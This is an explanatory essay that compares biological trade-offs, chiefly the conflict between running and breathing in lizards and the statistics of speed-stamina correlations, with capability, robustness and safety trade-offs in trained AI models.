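# Biological trade-offs as a model for trade-offs in trained AI systems

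## Trade-offs, constraints and trained models: the basic ideas

Developers want an AI model to do difficult tasks well, keep doing them well when the input changes, and refuse to help with serious harm. Improving one of these sometimes makes another worse. Must a model that becomes more capable, more robust or safer get worse in some other way?

Biologists have long asked whether an animal that gets better at one thing must get worse at another, and in some cases they know a mechanical reason why it must. Most lizards, for instance, breathe badly while they run, because running and breathing use the same trunk muscles in incompatible ways. Other losses are avoidable, or appear only when food is short. Biologists therefore have terms for distinguishing forced losses from accidental ones, and many of these terms also apply to trained models.

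### "Cannot" and "does not"

In *Trade-offs (and constraints) in organismal biology*, Garland, Downs and Ives (2022) write that the simplest kind of trade-off exists when "one trait cannot increase without a decrease in another". They emphasise "cannot", since many combinations of traits are missing from nature and their absence alone does not show that they are impossible. For example, lizard leg muscle contains three main types of fibre, and one of them, the slow oxidative type, is relatively rare in the species that biologists have sampled. Garland and colleagues know of no fundamental reason why a lizard with a high share of slow fibres could not exist. Perhaps selection has never favoured one.

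A trade-off in this sense is a causal relationship that may produce a negative correlation. For example, fast-twitch muscle fibres contract quickly and tire quickly, so an animal with a larger share of them tends to sprint faster and have less endurance. The trade-off is the effect of fibre type on both abilities. A chart of speed against endurance across many animals may show the resulting correlation, but the chart alone does not show what caused it.

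"Constraint" is a looser word, and biologists define it in several ways. Some mean the physical limits on the designs that evolution can explore. Others reserve the word for limits that neither the organism nor evolution can change much, unlike the balance in a trade-off, which can shift. A constraint can also apply to a single trait, such as maximum body size, and it creates a trade-off when it ties two or more traits together. For comparing animals with AI models, it is most useful to define a constraint broadly, as a limit on which combinations of properties a system can have or reach.

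Whether a trade-off is unavoidable also depends on what stays fixed. A wing on the back of a fast car presses the car onto the road in bends, but it also causes drag, which lowers top speed and uses more fuel. With a rigid wing, the designer has to choose between grip and low drag. A wing that pivots with speed avoids much of this loss, so the full loss is unavoidable only with a rigid wing. Similarly, a loss in an AI model may be unavoidable for one network under one training method but disappear with a larger network or a better method.

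### Six causes of trade-offs in organisms

Garland and colleagues sort trade-offs into six categories by cause. The categories overlap, and a single case can belong to more than one.

1. An allocation constraint arises when two functions draw on one limited resource. A female with a fixed amount of energy for a clutch can lay more eggs or bigger ones.
2. A functional conflict arises when two tasks demand incompatible things of the same part. In turtles the opening of the pelvis appears to limit the width of an egg, but the pelvis also has to work in walking and in drawing in the legs.
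3. Shared biochemical pathways tie traits together because one molecule acts in many places. High testosterone can increase muscle mass and territorial aggression, and it can also increase parasitism and reduce a father's care for his young.
4. Antagonistic pleiotropy is the case of a gene variant that helps one component of survival or reproduction and harms another. Mice with mutations that make the tumour-suppressing pathway of the gene *TP53* more active get fewer spontaneous tumours and show signs of ageing early.
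5. Ecological circumstances can attach a cost to a trait from outside. An animal that forages longer gets more energy and meets more predators. Where predators are rare the cost may vanish, since nothing about eating is dangerous in itself.
6. Sexual selection can favour traits that win mates and reduce survival, the peacock's tail being the usual example.

Allocation constraints, functional conflicts and shared pathways are mechanisms within an organism. Antagonistic pleiotropy mostly describes those same mechanisms at the level of genes, because a gene variant acts through hormones, tissues and energy budgets. Ecology and mate choice are external factors that determine which side of a trade-off is more advantageous.

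The mechanisms inside the organism are the ones that might have counterparts in an artificial neural network. A network has a finite number of adjustable values, and two skills might compete for them as eggs compete for energy. Two tasks might need the same internal feature to behave differently. A change to one internal signal might shift several behaviours together, roughly as a hormone does. These are hypotheses, and the resemblance to biology is not evidence for them, so researchers have to look for the mechanisms in actual networks.

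### The Pareto frontier and slack

Suppose that four models have the following scores, out of 100, for capability and for safety.

| Model | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 75 |
| C | 65 | 85 |
| D | 70 | 70 |

Model B dominates model D, in the language of optimisation, because it scores higher on both safety and capability. Nobody who cares only about these two scores has a reason to choose D. No model in the table dominates A, B or C. These three form the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that nobody can improve in one property without a loss in another. A developer who replaces A with B gains 15 points of safety but loses 10 of capability, and moving from B to C adds another 10 points of safety but loses 15 of capability.

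The developer of D does not face this trade-off. Moving from D to B adds 10 points of capability and 5 of safety. D has slack, meaning an unused resource or room for improvement that lets one property rise without lowering another.

So far, the frontier covers only four known models. If someone now trains a model E that scores 88 and 82, E dominates B, which shows that B had slack all along. A frontier drawn through existing systems shows only which combinations of scores none of them has reached. A trade-off in the strict sense depends on the frontier of possible systems, which a table of scores does not contain.

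Slack is also why a limited resource does not always force a trade-off. Garland and colleagues give the example of an animal that is active only by day and lives near the equator, so it has about twelve hours for everything it does. If it needs five hours to forage and three to maintain its nest, it can forage for up to four more hours without spending less time on its nest. The twelve-hour limit forces a choice only once the animal has filled the day. Studies of animals' time budgets suggest that many species have hours to spare.

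Tree lizards (*Urosaurus ornatus*) show the same pattern with energy. They heal wounds more slowly while they reproduce, but only when food is limited. How much healing slows depends on how scarce food is, and the slowing disappears when food returns. An experimenter who tested only one level of food could have missed the trade-off or mistaken it for a fixed trait of the lizards.

Using slack can also move a trade-off somewhere else. An animal with a set amount of energy for foraging must choose between more trips and longer ones. It can avoid that choice by using energy it would otherwise use to look for mates, but then foraging competes with mating. Anyone who measures only the number and length of trips will see both increase and miss the loss in mating. Similarly, an AI model's safety and mathematics could both improve while an ability that nobody tested gets worse.

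### How training works

The leading AI systems are neural networks. A network passes its input through layers of simple processing units, joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and a large model has many billions of them. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the parameters' values, which store what the model has learned.

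Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. For each parameter, the training program works out how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. This is the slope of the loss for that parameter, and all the slopes together form the gradient. Gradient training then adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that most reduces the loss, by the rule

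new value = old value − step size × slope

and repeats this a great many times.

A network with a single parameter *w* can show both how the training procedure works and how a conflict can arise in it. Let the loss on one task be (*w* − 3)², which is zero when *w* is 3. If *w* starts at 5, the loss is 4 and the slope is 4. With a step size of 0.1, *w* moves to 4.6 and the loss falls to 2.56. Now add a second task with loss (*w* − 1)². The same step reduces this loss from 16 to 12.96, even though the step was calculated only from the first loss. Both tasks keep improving until *w* reaches 3, so until then the network has slack. Between 3 and 1, improving either task makes the other worse, so every value in that range lies on the Pareto frontier. This is a simple example of a functional conflict, and it would disappear if each task had its own parameter. Real networks have many parameters,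 but many tasks share them, and it is rarely obvious which tasks need incompatible values.

Gradient training optimizes only the measured loss, so properties that the loss leaves out may improve, decline or stay the same.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual stages of training a large model. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. For a language model, the basic task is to predict the next piece of a text. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes the base model's behaviour and skills, and much of the work on safety happens here. One method, supervised fine-tuning, continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Another, reinforcement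 learning, rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

Post-training usually changes parameters that pre-training has already set. It can therefore disturb abilities that the developer meant to leave alone.

### Capability, robustness and safety as measured quantities

A capability is a kind of task a model can perform, together with how well the model performs it. Researchers usually measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are standard tests on a fixed set of tasks. Benchmark scores are convenient but narrower than the abilities they stand for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

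Robustness is how well performance survives changes to the input, including changes an adversary has chosen to make the model fail. It can differ a good deal from capability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. When they had to answer every variant correctly on every attempt, the same five averaged 85.8%. The test is deliberately harsh, since each family grew from a question that at least one of five calibration models had got wrong, so the figures are no guide to error rates in ordinary use. These models have almost no room to improve on single attempts, so a developer who watched only that score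 could miss a substantial loss of consistency.

A safety property is a measurable tendency in a model's behaviour that is relevant to harm, such as how often it gives dangerous instructions when asked. This differs from capability, which is what the model can do. A model may be able to write malicious software but reliably decline to. Safety also includes more than one property. A model that refused every request would never give dangerous instructions but would be useless, so researchers often also measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

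Using these measures, researchers have found patterns that look like trade-offs. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments on agents, which are large language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Across all the training set-ups, more safety went with less helpfulness, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training for both goals at once did not avoid this pattern. The researchers do not settle on a cause. It might be a basic interaction between safety and helpfulness, a shortage of data, or a weakness of their method, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Only a basic interaction would be a trade-off for models in general, because more data or a different method would remove the other two causes.

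Other experiments have found that a model can sometimes improve in one respect without getting worse in another. Safety fine-tuning often reduces a model's reasoning ability, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax or safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a change in the training data preserved reasoning at a similar or better level of safety. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), the safety training came earlier, between pre-training and post-training. It made the base models safer and supported their performance on general tasks, and the safety gain lasted through later fine-tuning.

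Capability training can also damage safety. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, studied models that had become less safe after training in step-by-step reasoning. The original safety mechanisms were still in the network, but the new training had masked them. Reactivating them made four reasoning models significantly safer without compromising their reasoning.

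Each of the three results provides a real system that corresponds to model E in the example above. Each shows that the earlier models were not at the limit of what was possible, and that their losses were of the "does not" kind. A single success does not show how much room for improvement remains in the improved models.

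## Why most lizards cannot run and breathe well at once

Running takes more oxygen than resting, so most vertebrates breathe harder when they run. But above a slow walk, several kinds of lizard move less air through their lungs the faster they go, and they make up for it after they stop. In 1987, David Carrier proposed that this happens because running and breathing place conflicting demands on the trunk muscles, an explanation biologists call Carrier's constraint.

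### One set of muscles, two jobs

A lizard's legs stick out to the sides. With this sprawling gait, its trunk bends left and then right as it moves, and muscles in the trunk wall contract on one side at a time.

A lizard uses the same muscles on the left and right of its trunk to run and to breathe. To breathe in, it contracts both sides together, which swings the ribs forward and outward. This enlarges the chest and lowers the pressure inside, so air flows in. During a run, the two sides contract alternately, switching every half stride, which leaves little time for them to contract together for a full breath.

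Carrier (1987), in *The evolution of locomotor stamina in tetrapods*, traced the problem to the move from water to land. The fish ancestors of land vertebrates used their trunk muscles to swim and filled their lungs by pumping air with the mouth. When their descendants began to breathe by moving their ribs, they used the trunk muscles for both movement and breathing. Carrier suggested that the earliest four-legged animals may have been unable to walk and breathe at the same time. On his account, the ancestors of modern lizards kept this problem and came to rely on short bursts of activity or on passive defences, while the ancestors of birds and mammals evolved body shapes that let them move and breathe at once.

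Researchers took X-ray films of three savannah monitors, from Africa, and three tegus, from South America, as the lizards walked slowly on a treadmill. With each stride, every rib turned at its joint with the spine, forward on one side and backward on the other, according to the University of Utah's *Ribs evolved for movement first* (2020). To breathe in, a lizard needs the ribs on both sides to swing forward.

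In a popular explanation of the constraint, given in Bionity's encyclopedia article *Carrier's constraint*, the sideways bend squeezes one lung and expands the other, so stale air passes between them instead of leaving the body. In his abstract, Carrier describes one-sided muscle contractions that interfere with the two-sided movements of breathing, but he does not mention air passing between the lungs.

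Both accounts could be true, since a bending trunk might also push some air from one lung to the other. But if bending alone were the problem, any animal that bends sideways as it walks should breathe badly, whichever muscles it breathes with. Alligators bend sideways and breathe freely, as described below. This favours the muscular account, in which an animal can avoid the problem by breathing with other muscles.

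### Measuring the air and the muscles

Carrier first measured airflow by placing a heated sensor over one nostril and calculating the flow from how fast the sensor lost heat. He tested green iguanas, black spiny-tailed iguanas, savannah monitors and water monitors. Carrier (1989), in *Ventilatory action of the hypaxial muscles of the lizard Iguana iguana*, summed up the result: "The faster these lizards run the less they breathe." In all four species, each breath became smaller as the animal sped up beyond a walk. The lizards took more breaths per minute, but not enough to make up the difference.

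Airflow measurements alone could not explain why, and nobody had yet established which muscles a lizard breathes with, so Carrier implanted electrodes in the trunk muscles of green iguanas. At first he found no muscle that was active when the animals breathed in. Their ribs moved forward, and only the intercostals, the muscles between the ribs, could move them, yet the intercostals seemed inactive.

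Iguanas breathe with slow fibres, which produce much weaker electrical signals than the twitch fibres that power quick movements. So Carrier put flat electrodes directly over the slow fibres, on the inner surface of the intercostals, and changed his filters to let low frequencies through. He found that the intercostals between the front ribs were active throughout each inward breath, on both sides of the body at once. Their activity was stronger during deeper breaths. Two other muscles, deeper in the body wall, pushed the air out.

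The intercostals also help to move and steady the trunk, using both twitch and slow fibres. Having two kinds of fibre does not remove the conflict with breathing, because the slow fibres do both jobs and both kinds pull on the same ribs. A rib cannot swing forward for a breath while stronger fibres are pulling it elsewhere.

Carrier also recorded the intercostal muscles of iguanas and found that when the animals walk, these muscles stop contracting in time with the breath and instead contract on one side at a time (Carrier, 1996, *Function of the intercostal muscles in trotting dogs*). He believes that they steady the trunk against twisting. Other recordings suggest that trunk muscles of this kind bend the lizard's body sideways. Both functions require one side to contract without the other, so either would conflict with breathing.

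### The conflict with the blood measurements

If a running lizard breathes too little, its arterial blood should contain less oxygen and more carbon dioxide. Mitchell, Gleeson and Bennett (1981) found no such change in green iguanas and savannah monitors on a treadmill, which implied that both species breathed enough.

Their estimate of breathing was indirect. It relied on a standard relation from mammalian physiology:

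effective ventilation ∝ carbon dioxide output ÷ carbon dioxide pressure in arterial blood

The relation holds if arterial blood has the same carbon dioxide pressure as the air in the lungs. In reptiles, some blood can bypass the lungs within the heart. If less blood does so during exercise, arterial carbon dioxide falls with no extra breathing, and the formula overestimates breathing. Timing was also a problem, because lizards often stop and start, even on a treadmill, and one that breathed only in the pauses might still keep its blood gases steady.

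Wang, Carrier and Hicks (1997), in *Ventilation and gas exchange in lizards during locomotion*, therefore measured airflow and gas exchange directly in the same two species. They ran five savannah monitors and five green iguanas on a treadmill at 35 °C, with a flow meter connected to the nostrils. In many of the monitor trials they also collected the exhaled air in a bag, and its volume almost exactly matched the meter's reading.

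The trial speeds were moderate, reaching 0.83 metres per second for the monitors, which can sprint at about 2.0, and 1.11 for the iguanas, which can sprint at about 4.5. But these speeds were well above each species' maximum aerobic speed, where oxygen uptake reaches its limit. That is only 0.14 metres per second for the iguana and between 0.33 and 0.54 for the monitor.

The table gives average results for the iguanas, in millilitres per kilogram of body mass per minute. Ventilation is the volume of air breathed.

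| Green iguanas | Ventilation | Oxygen uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Before exercise | 282 | 5.9 |
| At 0.28 m/s | 747 | 10.0 |
| At the two highest speeds | 506 | 6.7 |
| Highest value just after stopping | 925 | 12.0 |

Ventilation fell by about a third between the slowest speed and the fastest ones, although the muscles were working harder. When the animals stopped, it rose above its level at any running speed. The slowest speed tested was 0.28 metres per second, so ventilation during running may peak at a lower speed. Carrier's earlier measurements of about 900 at 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second suggest this.

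Iguanas breathe harder after a run because stopping allows them to, not because their breathing is slow to increase. Wang and colleagues tested this by having iguanas run for 30 seconds and then rest for two minutes, six or seven times in a row. If the response were merely slow, ventilation should have stayed high when an animal that was already breathing hard began to run again. Instead, it dropped during every run compared with the rest before it.

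The monitors behaved differently. Their ventilation rose from 102 before exercise to 771 at 0.56 metres per second, while their oxygen uptake rose from 3.9 to 12.6. They went from breathing about 26 millilitres of air for each millilitre of oxygen to about 61, so their air supply grew faster than their need for oxygen. When they stopped, ventilation fell at once. Running made their evenly spaced breaths abrupt and irregular, but they still moved plenty of air.

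These results resolve much of the earlier disagreement. Mitchell and colleagues had tested iguanas only up to 0.28 metres per second, where iguanas still breathe well, so their blood measurements do not contradict a decline at higher speeds. Carrier's airflow figures for monitors were probably too low. His figure of 304 at 0.8 metres per second came from a sensor he had calibrated on the airflow after exercise, when he expected the fastest flow. The fastest flow actually came during the run, and the error was likely larger in monitors than in iguanas.

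The sample was small and selective. About half of the iguanas the researchers bought could not keep pace with the treadmill, and some adopted defensive postures and thrashed their tails. The results come from the five that ran consistently. Running on a treadmill is also unusual for lizards, most of which either walk slowly or sprint briefly in the wild.

The decline also does not prove that the muscles are physically unable to do both jobs, because the iguana's nervous system might reduce breathing during a run. Wang and colleagues reply that natural selection would favour such a reflex only if breathing during a run wasted energy or slowed the animal. On that view, the reflex would itself be a response to the mechanical conflict. This is plausible, but it is an evolutionary argument rather than a measurement.

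### The monitor's throat pump

Savannah monitors have a sprawling gait and bend sideways, as iguanas do, yet they can breathe while they run. Wang and colleagues thought that the monitors' ancestors had probably shared the iguana's problem and that monitors had since evolved a way around it. They suggested that monitors might use their front ribs for breathing and the rest for movement, or might push air into their lungs with the throat, as other researchers had seen them do after exercise.

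A throat pump fills the lungs without using the ribs. The animal lowers the floor of its mouth and throat to draw air in, then raises it to force the air into the lungs (Brainerd and Owerkowicz, 2006). The muscles involved derive from those that fish use to pump water over their gills. A lizard can use its throat muscles mid-stride because they play no part in bending the trunk.

Owerkowicz, Farmer, Hicks and Brainerd tested the idea in 1999 by disabling the throat pump in monitor lizards and measuring their breathing again as they walked and ran. Without the pump, the monitors could no longer increase their breathing to match their speed. They had the same constraint as the iguana, but the pump had hidden it in intact animals.

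The 1999 experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison between species because only the throat pump stopped working, while the animal and its gait stayed the same. Iguanas and monitors differ in many ways besides the throat, including the heart, the lungs and the general level of activity. The comparison between species still supports the same conclusion. In McGraw Hill's textbook account, highly active lizard species used the throat pump and less active ones did not.

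### Alligators, mammals, birds and lizards on two legs

Alligators are a good test because they also bend sideways as they walk. Yet they take large breaths without interruption from their steps, and they breathe more as they speed up. When they stop, their ventilation drops immediately, as a monitor lizard's does. Carrier and Farmer (2000), in *The Integration of Ventilation and Locomotion in Archosaurs*, conclude that walking alligators breathe much more than they need to.

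Alligators can run and breathe well at once because they have extra breathing machinery. Their pubic bones, at the front of the pelvis, are attached by movable joints. To breathe in, an alligator swings these bones downward, which makes room in the belly. A muscle then pulls the internal organs back into that room, and the lungs expand into the space in front of them. The ribs help, but they don't have to expand the lungs alone. Farmer and Carrier (2000) point out in *Ventilation and gas exchange during treadmill locomotion in the American alligator* that Carrier had predicted in 1987 that crocodilians would escape the constraint. Because he made this prediction before the measurements, it is stronger evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards.

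Mammals have a diaphragm, a sheet of muscle beneath the lungs that draws in air without bending the trunk. Running and breathing still make competing demands on the muscles between their ribs, as Carrier's work on four trotting dogs shows. A warm, panting dog usually takes two breaths per stride, and while the two rhythms match, nobody can tell whether a muscle is working for breathing or for running. Sometimes the rhythms drifted apart, and then the muscles between the bony parts of the ribs kept time with the stride, while those near the breastbone, between the cartilage ends of the ribs, always followed the inward breath. Dogs therefore use separate sets of rib muscles for running and breathing, while an iguana uses the same set for both.

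Running also helps pump a mammal's lungs, because a galloping mammal bends up and down and so compresses both lungs together. Perry and Carrier (2006), in *The Coupled Evolution of Breathing and Locomotion as a Game of Leapfrog*, put the contribution of body movement at no more than about 20% of each breath. The animal's breathing muscles still move most of the air.

Birds hold the trunk stiff and keep their legs beneath them, so they do not bend from side to side. They can also breathe with the pelvis. In anaesthetised pigeons resting on the breastbone, a back muscle lifted the pelvis with each inhalation and enlarged the body cavity. X-ray films of magpies show that in some birds the pelvis rocks in time with the wings, in a direction that would help breathing. It is unclear whether muscles drive this movement in flight or the wingbeat merely causes it.

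Some lizards, such as basilisks, can run on their hind legs. This might free the trunk muscles from some of their one-sided work, but a lizard on two legs can still swing its hips and bend its trunk. We would know that running upright helps breathing only if such a lizard breathed better on two legs than on four at the same speed.

### Does breathing limit stamina?

Carrier made a larger claim as well: that poor breathing is why lizards tire so quickly. The evidence for this is weaker. (It is also a separate question from whether faster lizard species have less endurance, which Albuquerque et al. (2015) discuss.)

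Oxygen enters the lungs with the air, crosses into the blood, travels round the body as the heart pumps, and then crosses into the muscle cells. Breathing more helps only if the air supply is what limits this process. If blood already leaves the lungs with all the oxygen it can carry, extra air makes no difference.

Air supply does not seem to limit sustained activity in savannah monitors. They breathe more air than their oxygen uptake requires, and at a slow walk the oxygen pressure in the blood returning from their lungs rises. Earlier researchers had concluded that circulation limits sustained activity in both monitors and iguanas, because heart output and oxygen uptake reach their maximums at about the same speed.

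It is harder to tell what limits oxygen uptake in running iguanas. At the highest speeds they took up 6.7 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram per minute, and after stopping they took up as much as 12.0, so their bodies could take in more oxygen than they did while running. The drop in breathing is an obvious possible cause, but an iguana's blood flow also seems to increase when it stops, so the jump in oxygen uptake does not show whether breathing or circulation was the limit. Wang and colleagues noted that nobody had measured every stage of oxygen transport in a single species of reptile.

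The trunk muscles may also impair circulation. Perry and Carrier cite experiments in which the activity of these muscles during movement reduced the circulatory capacity of lizards. In savannah monitors, higher pressure in the abdomen during exercise limits the return of blood to the heart. A throat pump can let a monitor breathe well while running, but it doesn't remove this limit, so the way the monitor runs can still restrict its blood supply.

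The narrower claim is better supported. Running reduces an iguana's ability to breathe with its ribs, whatever limits its endurance. It can still sprint because muscles can work briefly without fresh oxygen. Its top speed is about thirty times its maximum aerobic speed.

### Four conditions for a forced cost

None of these biologists reduces the constraint to a list of conditions. Their results do suggest one, however, and the following list is an inference from the experiments, not a finding of any of them. Better performance of one function must cost another when all four conditions hold:

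1. Both functions use the same part.
2. They demand incompatible things of that part at the same time.
3. There is no slack, so the part cannot meet the extra demand with capacity to spare.
4. No other part can take over either function.

A fast-running iguana meets all four conditions. It uses its intercostal muscles and ribs for both breathing and running. Running requires the muscles on each side to work in turn, while breathing requires both sides to work together. At high speed, the muscles cannot do more of one without doing less of the other. The iguana has no other way to pump enough air to make up the loss.

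Change any one of these and the cost should shrink or disappear. The cases above allow several such comparisons.

| Case | Condition that fails | What happens to breathing |
|---|---|---|
| Iguana running fast | None | It falls as speed rises |
| Iguana at a slow walk | No slack | It rises well above the resting level |
| Iguana resting between runs | Incompatible demands at the same time | It rises above the running level |
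| Intact monitor running | No other part able to take over | It rises with the demand for oxygen |
| Monitor with its throat pump disabled | None | It no longer keeps up with speed |
| Alligator walking | No other part able to take over | It rises with speed |

The iguana meets the fourth condition and the monitor does not. Both animals use the same trunk muscles for running and breathing, and in both the two demands conflict during a stride. But the monitor also has a throat pump that can take over part of the breathing. With the pump disabled, the monitor meets the fourth condition too, and running interferes with its breathing.

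The evidence for the four conditions is uneven. Researchers tested the fourth by intervention, and the repeated runs come close to a test of the second, because the same iguanas breathed better as soon as they stopped running. The third condition, no slack, is harder to test. We can infer slack when breathing and speed rise together, but nobody measured the muscles' spare capacity directly. Without that measurement, "no slack" can end up merely describing whatever happened at the speed where breathing began to fall. To predict that speed, a researcher would need to measure the spare capacity first and then calculate when breathing should begin to fall.

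The monitor lizard also shows that a conflict can be easy to miss. Someone who measured only healthy monitors would see running and breathing increase together and might conclude that the two do not compete. That would be true of the whole animal under those conditions but not of its trunk muscles, and it would not help anyone predict what happens when the throat pump stops working.

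## Why correlations across animals or models do not settle the question

Biologists could test the monitor lizard's throat pump by disabling it. They can't do this for most pairs of traits, so they measure both traits in many species and check whether species that do well on one do badly on the other. AI researchers often compare models in the same way using published test scores, because anyone can collect scores but few people can retrain a large model. In lizards, this method has given conflicting results on whether fast runners tire sooner.

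### Two lizard studies that disagree

Muscle physiology suggests that speed should trade off against stamina, since fast-twitch fibres tire quickly. Vanhooydonck, Van Damme and Aerts (2001), in *Speed and Stamina Trade-off in Lacertid Lizards*, tested this in 12 species. They chased each lizard down a 2.5-metre track lined with photocells and took its best speed over any 25 centimetres in five runs. To measure stamina, they ran it on a treadmill at 0.22 metres per second and timed how long it took to become too tired to turn over when laid on its back.

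Body size can affect both measures, so the researchers compared each species' results with those predicted from its body length. The correlation between speed and stamina was −0.79, on a scale from −1 (a perfect negative relationship) to +1 (a perfect positive one). The fastest species, *Latastia longicaudata*, reached 3.34 metres per second and lasted 52 seconds on the treadmill, while the slowest, *Lacerta vivipara*, reached 0.87 metres per second and lasted more than six minutes.

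Closely related species resemble each other through shared ancestry, so the twelve species cannot be treated as independent data points. Vanhooydonck and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the differences that had arisen at each fork of the family tree. When one branch had become faster than its neighbour, it had usually lost stamina. The correlation barely changed, at −0.75.

Albuquerque, Bonine and Garland (2015), in *Speed and Endurance Do Not Trade Off in Phrynosomatid Lizards*, expected to find a trade-off between speed and endurance in 14 species of a North American family that includes the horned lizards and fence lizards. They measured top speed by speeding up a treadmill until each lizard could go no faster. They measured endurance with the treadmill at 0.28 metres per second, stopping when ten taps in a row failed to keep the animal going. They adjusted for body length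 and temperature, and in some versions for stockiness or for the branch of the family. Every version gave a positive correlation between speed and endurance, from +0.23 to +0.47, though none was statistically significant. Adding nine species from other parts of the lizard tree did not make the correlation negative.

Fourteen species are too few to rule out a mild trade-off. At that sample size, a measured correlation of +0.23 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to +0.7, by the usual approximation. A relationship as steep as the one in the lacertids is much harder to reconcile with the data.

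Albuquerque and colleagues found little support for the idea that a trade-off appears only in animals near the limits of performance, because their lizards were generally faster than the lacertids and had similar endurance times. They also suggested that their family varies more in its legs, muscles and hearts. A lineage that can evolve longer legs, a bigger heart and a higher oxygen uptake together may gain both speed and stamina. But the two families may not differ in whether they show a trade-off, since a 2014 study of 17 lacertid species found none either. That study measured stamina differently, on a circular track at the lizards' preferred speed.

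Even the negative correlation found in 2001 is weaker evidence of a constraint than it looks. It arises partly because no lacertid in the sample was both fast and enduring, and partly because none was both slow and quick to tire. But a slow lizard that tires quickly must be possible. Vanhooydonck and colleagues remark that smaller leg muscles would probably be enough to produce one, and they attribute its absence to natural selection. Only the absence of lizards with both speed and endurance could reflect a constraint.

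One of the nine additional species in the 2015 study comes close to filling that gap. *Aspidoscelis tigris*, a whiptail lizard, sprinted at 4.27 metres per second and lasted over 20 minutes on the treadmill on average. A lizard can therefore be both fast and enduring. Lacertids might still face a limit of their own, but nobody has found its physical cause. Vanhooydonck and colleagues measured body mass and leg length, and neither explained stamina. They did not examine muscle fibres, because that would have meant killing the animals, and many of the species are protected.

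### How one trade-off can produce either correlation

Even if every lizard in a population faces the same trade-off between two traits, the traits may still be positively correlated across the population. Van Noordwijk and de Jong (1986) explained why in *Acquisition and Allocation of Resources*, using what biologists now call the Y-model because it describes one stream of resource dividing into two branches.

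An animal acquires an amount of resource *A*, such as energy. It puts a fraction *B* into one trait and the rest into another:

first trait = *AB*

second trait = *A*(1 − *B*)

For any single animal with *A* fixed, this is purely an allocation constraint. If an animal with 10 units raises *B* from 0.5 to 0.6, it moves one unit from the second trait to the first.

However, animals differ in how much food they find (*A*) as well as in how they divide it between traits (*B*). An animal that finds twice as much food as its neighbour can put more into both traits. Similarly, a pound that a family spends on its house cannot go on its car, yet richer families tend to have bigger houses and better cars.

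The covariance shows which effect wins. It is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages, and it has the same sign as the correlation. Let *m* be the mean of *B*, and assume that *A* and *B* are independent, so that well-fed animals divide their resource no differently from hungry ones. The product of the two traits is *A*²*B*(1 − *B*), and independence allows us to average its two factors separately:

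mean of *A*² = mean(*A*)² + var(*A*)

mean of *B*(1 − *B*) = *m*(1 − *m*) − var(*B*)

The product of the two traits' averages is mean(*A*)² · *m*(1 − *m*). Multiplying the two lines above and subtracting this leaves

covariance = var(*A*) · *m*(1 − *m*) − var(*B*) · (mean(*A*)² + var(*A*))

Differences in acquisition raise the covariance through the first term, and differences in allocation lower it through the second. The table shows this for a population with a mean *A* of 10, a mean *B* of 0.5 and a standard deviation in *B* of 0.1. Only the variation in how much of the resource the animals acquire changes across the table.

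| Standard deviation of *A* | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.76 | −0.60 |
| 3 | +1.16 | +0.35 |
| 10 | +23.00 | +0.85 |

The correlation changes sign when the standard deviation of *A* is about 2.04. A biologist who sampled the first population would report a trade-off, and one who sampled the last would report that the traits support each other. Within each animal in both populations, though, one trait still loses a unit for every unit the other gains.

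The formula is easy to misuse because the correlation can be negative even when allocation varies less than acquisition. In the top row of the table, the variance of *A* is 1 and the variance of *B* is only 0.01, but the correlation is still negative because the formula multiplies the variance of *B* by the squared mean of *A*. Roff and Fairbairn (2007), in *The evolution of trade-offs*, concluded that biologists had misunderstood the model's central equation and had made wrong predictions and run faulty tests as a result. The formula also assumes that acquisition and allocation are independent. If better-fed animals divide their resource differently, it needs further terms.

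The same reasoning may help explain the lizard results, although running does not divide neatly into two branches. Most studies that compared individuals within one species of snake or lizard found either no correlation between speed and stamina or a positive one. Vanhooydonck and colleagues suggest that an animal in good condition, or a highly motivated one, may do better on both tests. Condition would then act like *A* and could hide a trade-off between speed and stamina in the muscles.

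### Negative correlations without a conflict

A correlation can also suggest a trade-off that doesn't exist, for example when the data are percentages. Biologists usually record muscle fibre types as percentages, because counting every fibre in a muscle is too laborious. The percentages must add up to 100, so when one type's share rises, the others' combined share must fall.

Garland and colleagues demonstrated the effect by generating three unrelated random variables in a spreadsheet and turning them into shares of a total, as if they were three types of muscle fibre. The shares were negatively correlated. If three shares always add up to one and vary equally, the correlation between any two of them averages −0.5. With only two shares, it is exactly −1.

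When the total is fixed, as with the hours in a day, a trade-off between percentages reflects a real limit. But a muscle can grow. If an animal adds fast fibres and keeps all its slow ones, its percentage of slow fibres still falls. AI evaluations contain many such percentages. If graders sort every response as "complied", "refused" or "partly complied", the three rates must add up to 100%, so in any model one rate can rise only if at least one other falls.

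Selection can also produce a negative correlation between traits that do not constrain each other. The Oikos blog post *Why expect trade-offs in ecology and evolution?* (2011), which adapts an argument Nick Rowe made about economics, compares the possible combinations of two useful traits to the holes a shotgun makes in a target. The holes are scattered at random, so the two traits are uncorrelated. If competition then removes every type that another type beats on both traits, only the upper-right edge of the scatter survives, and that edge almost always slopes downward.

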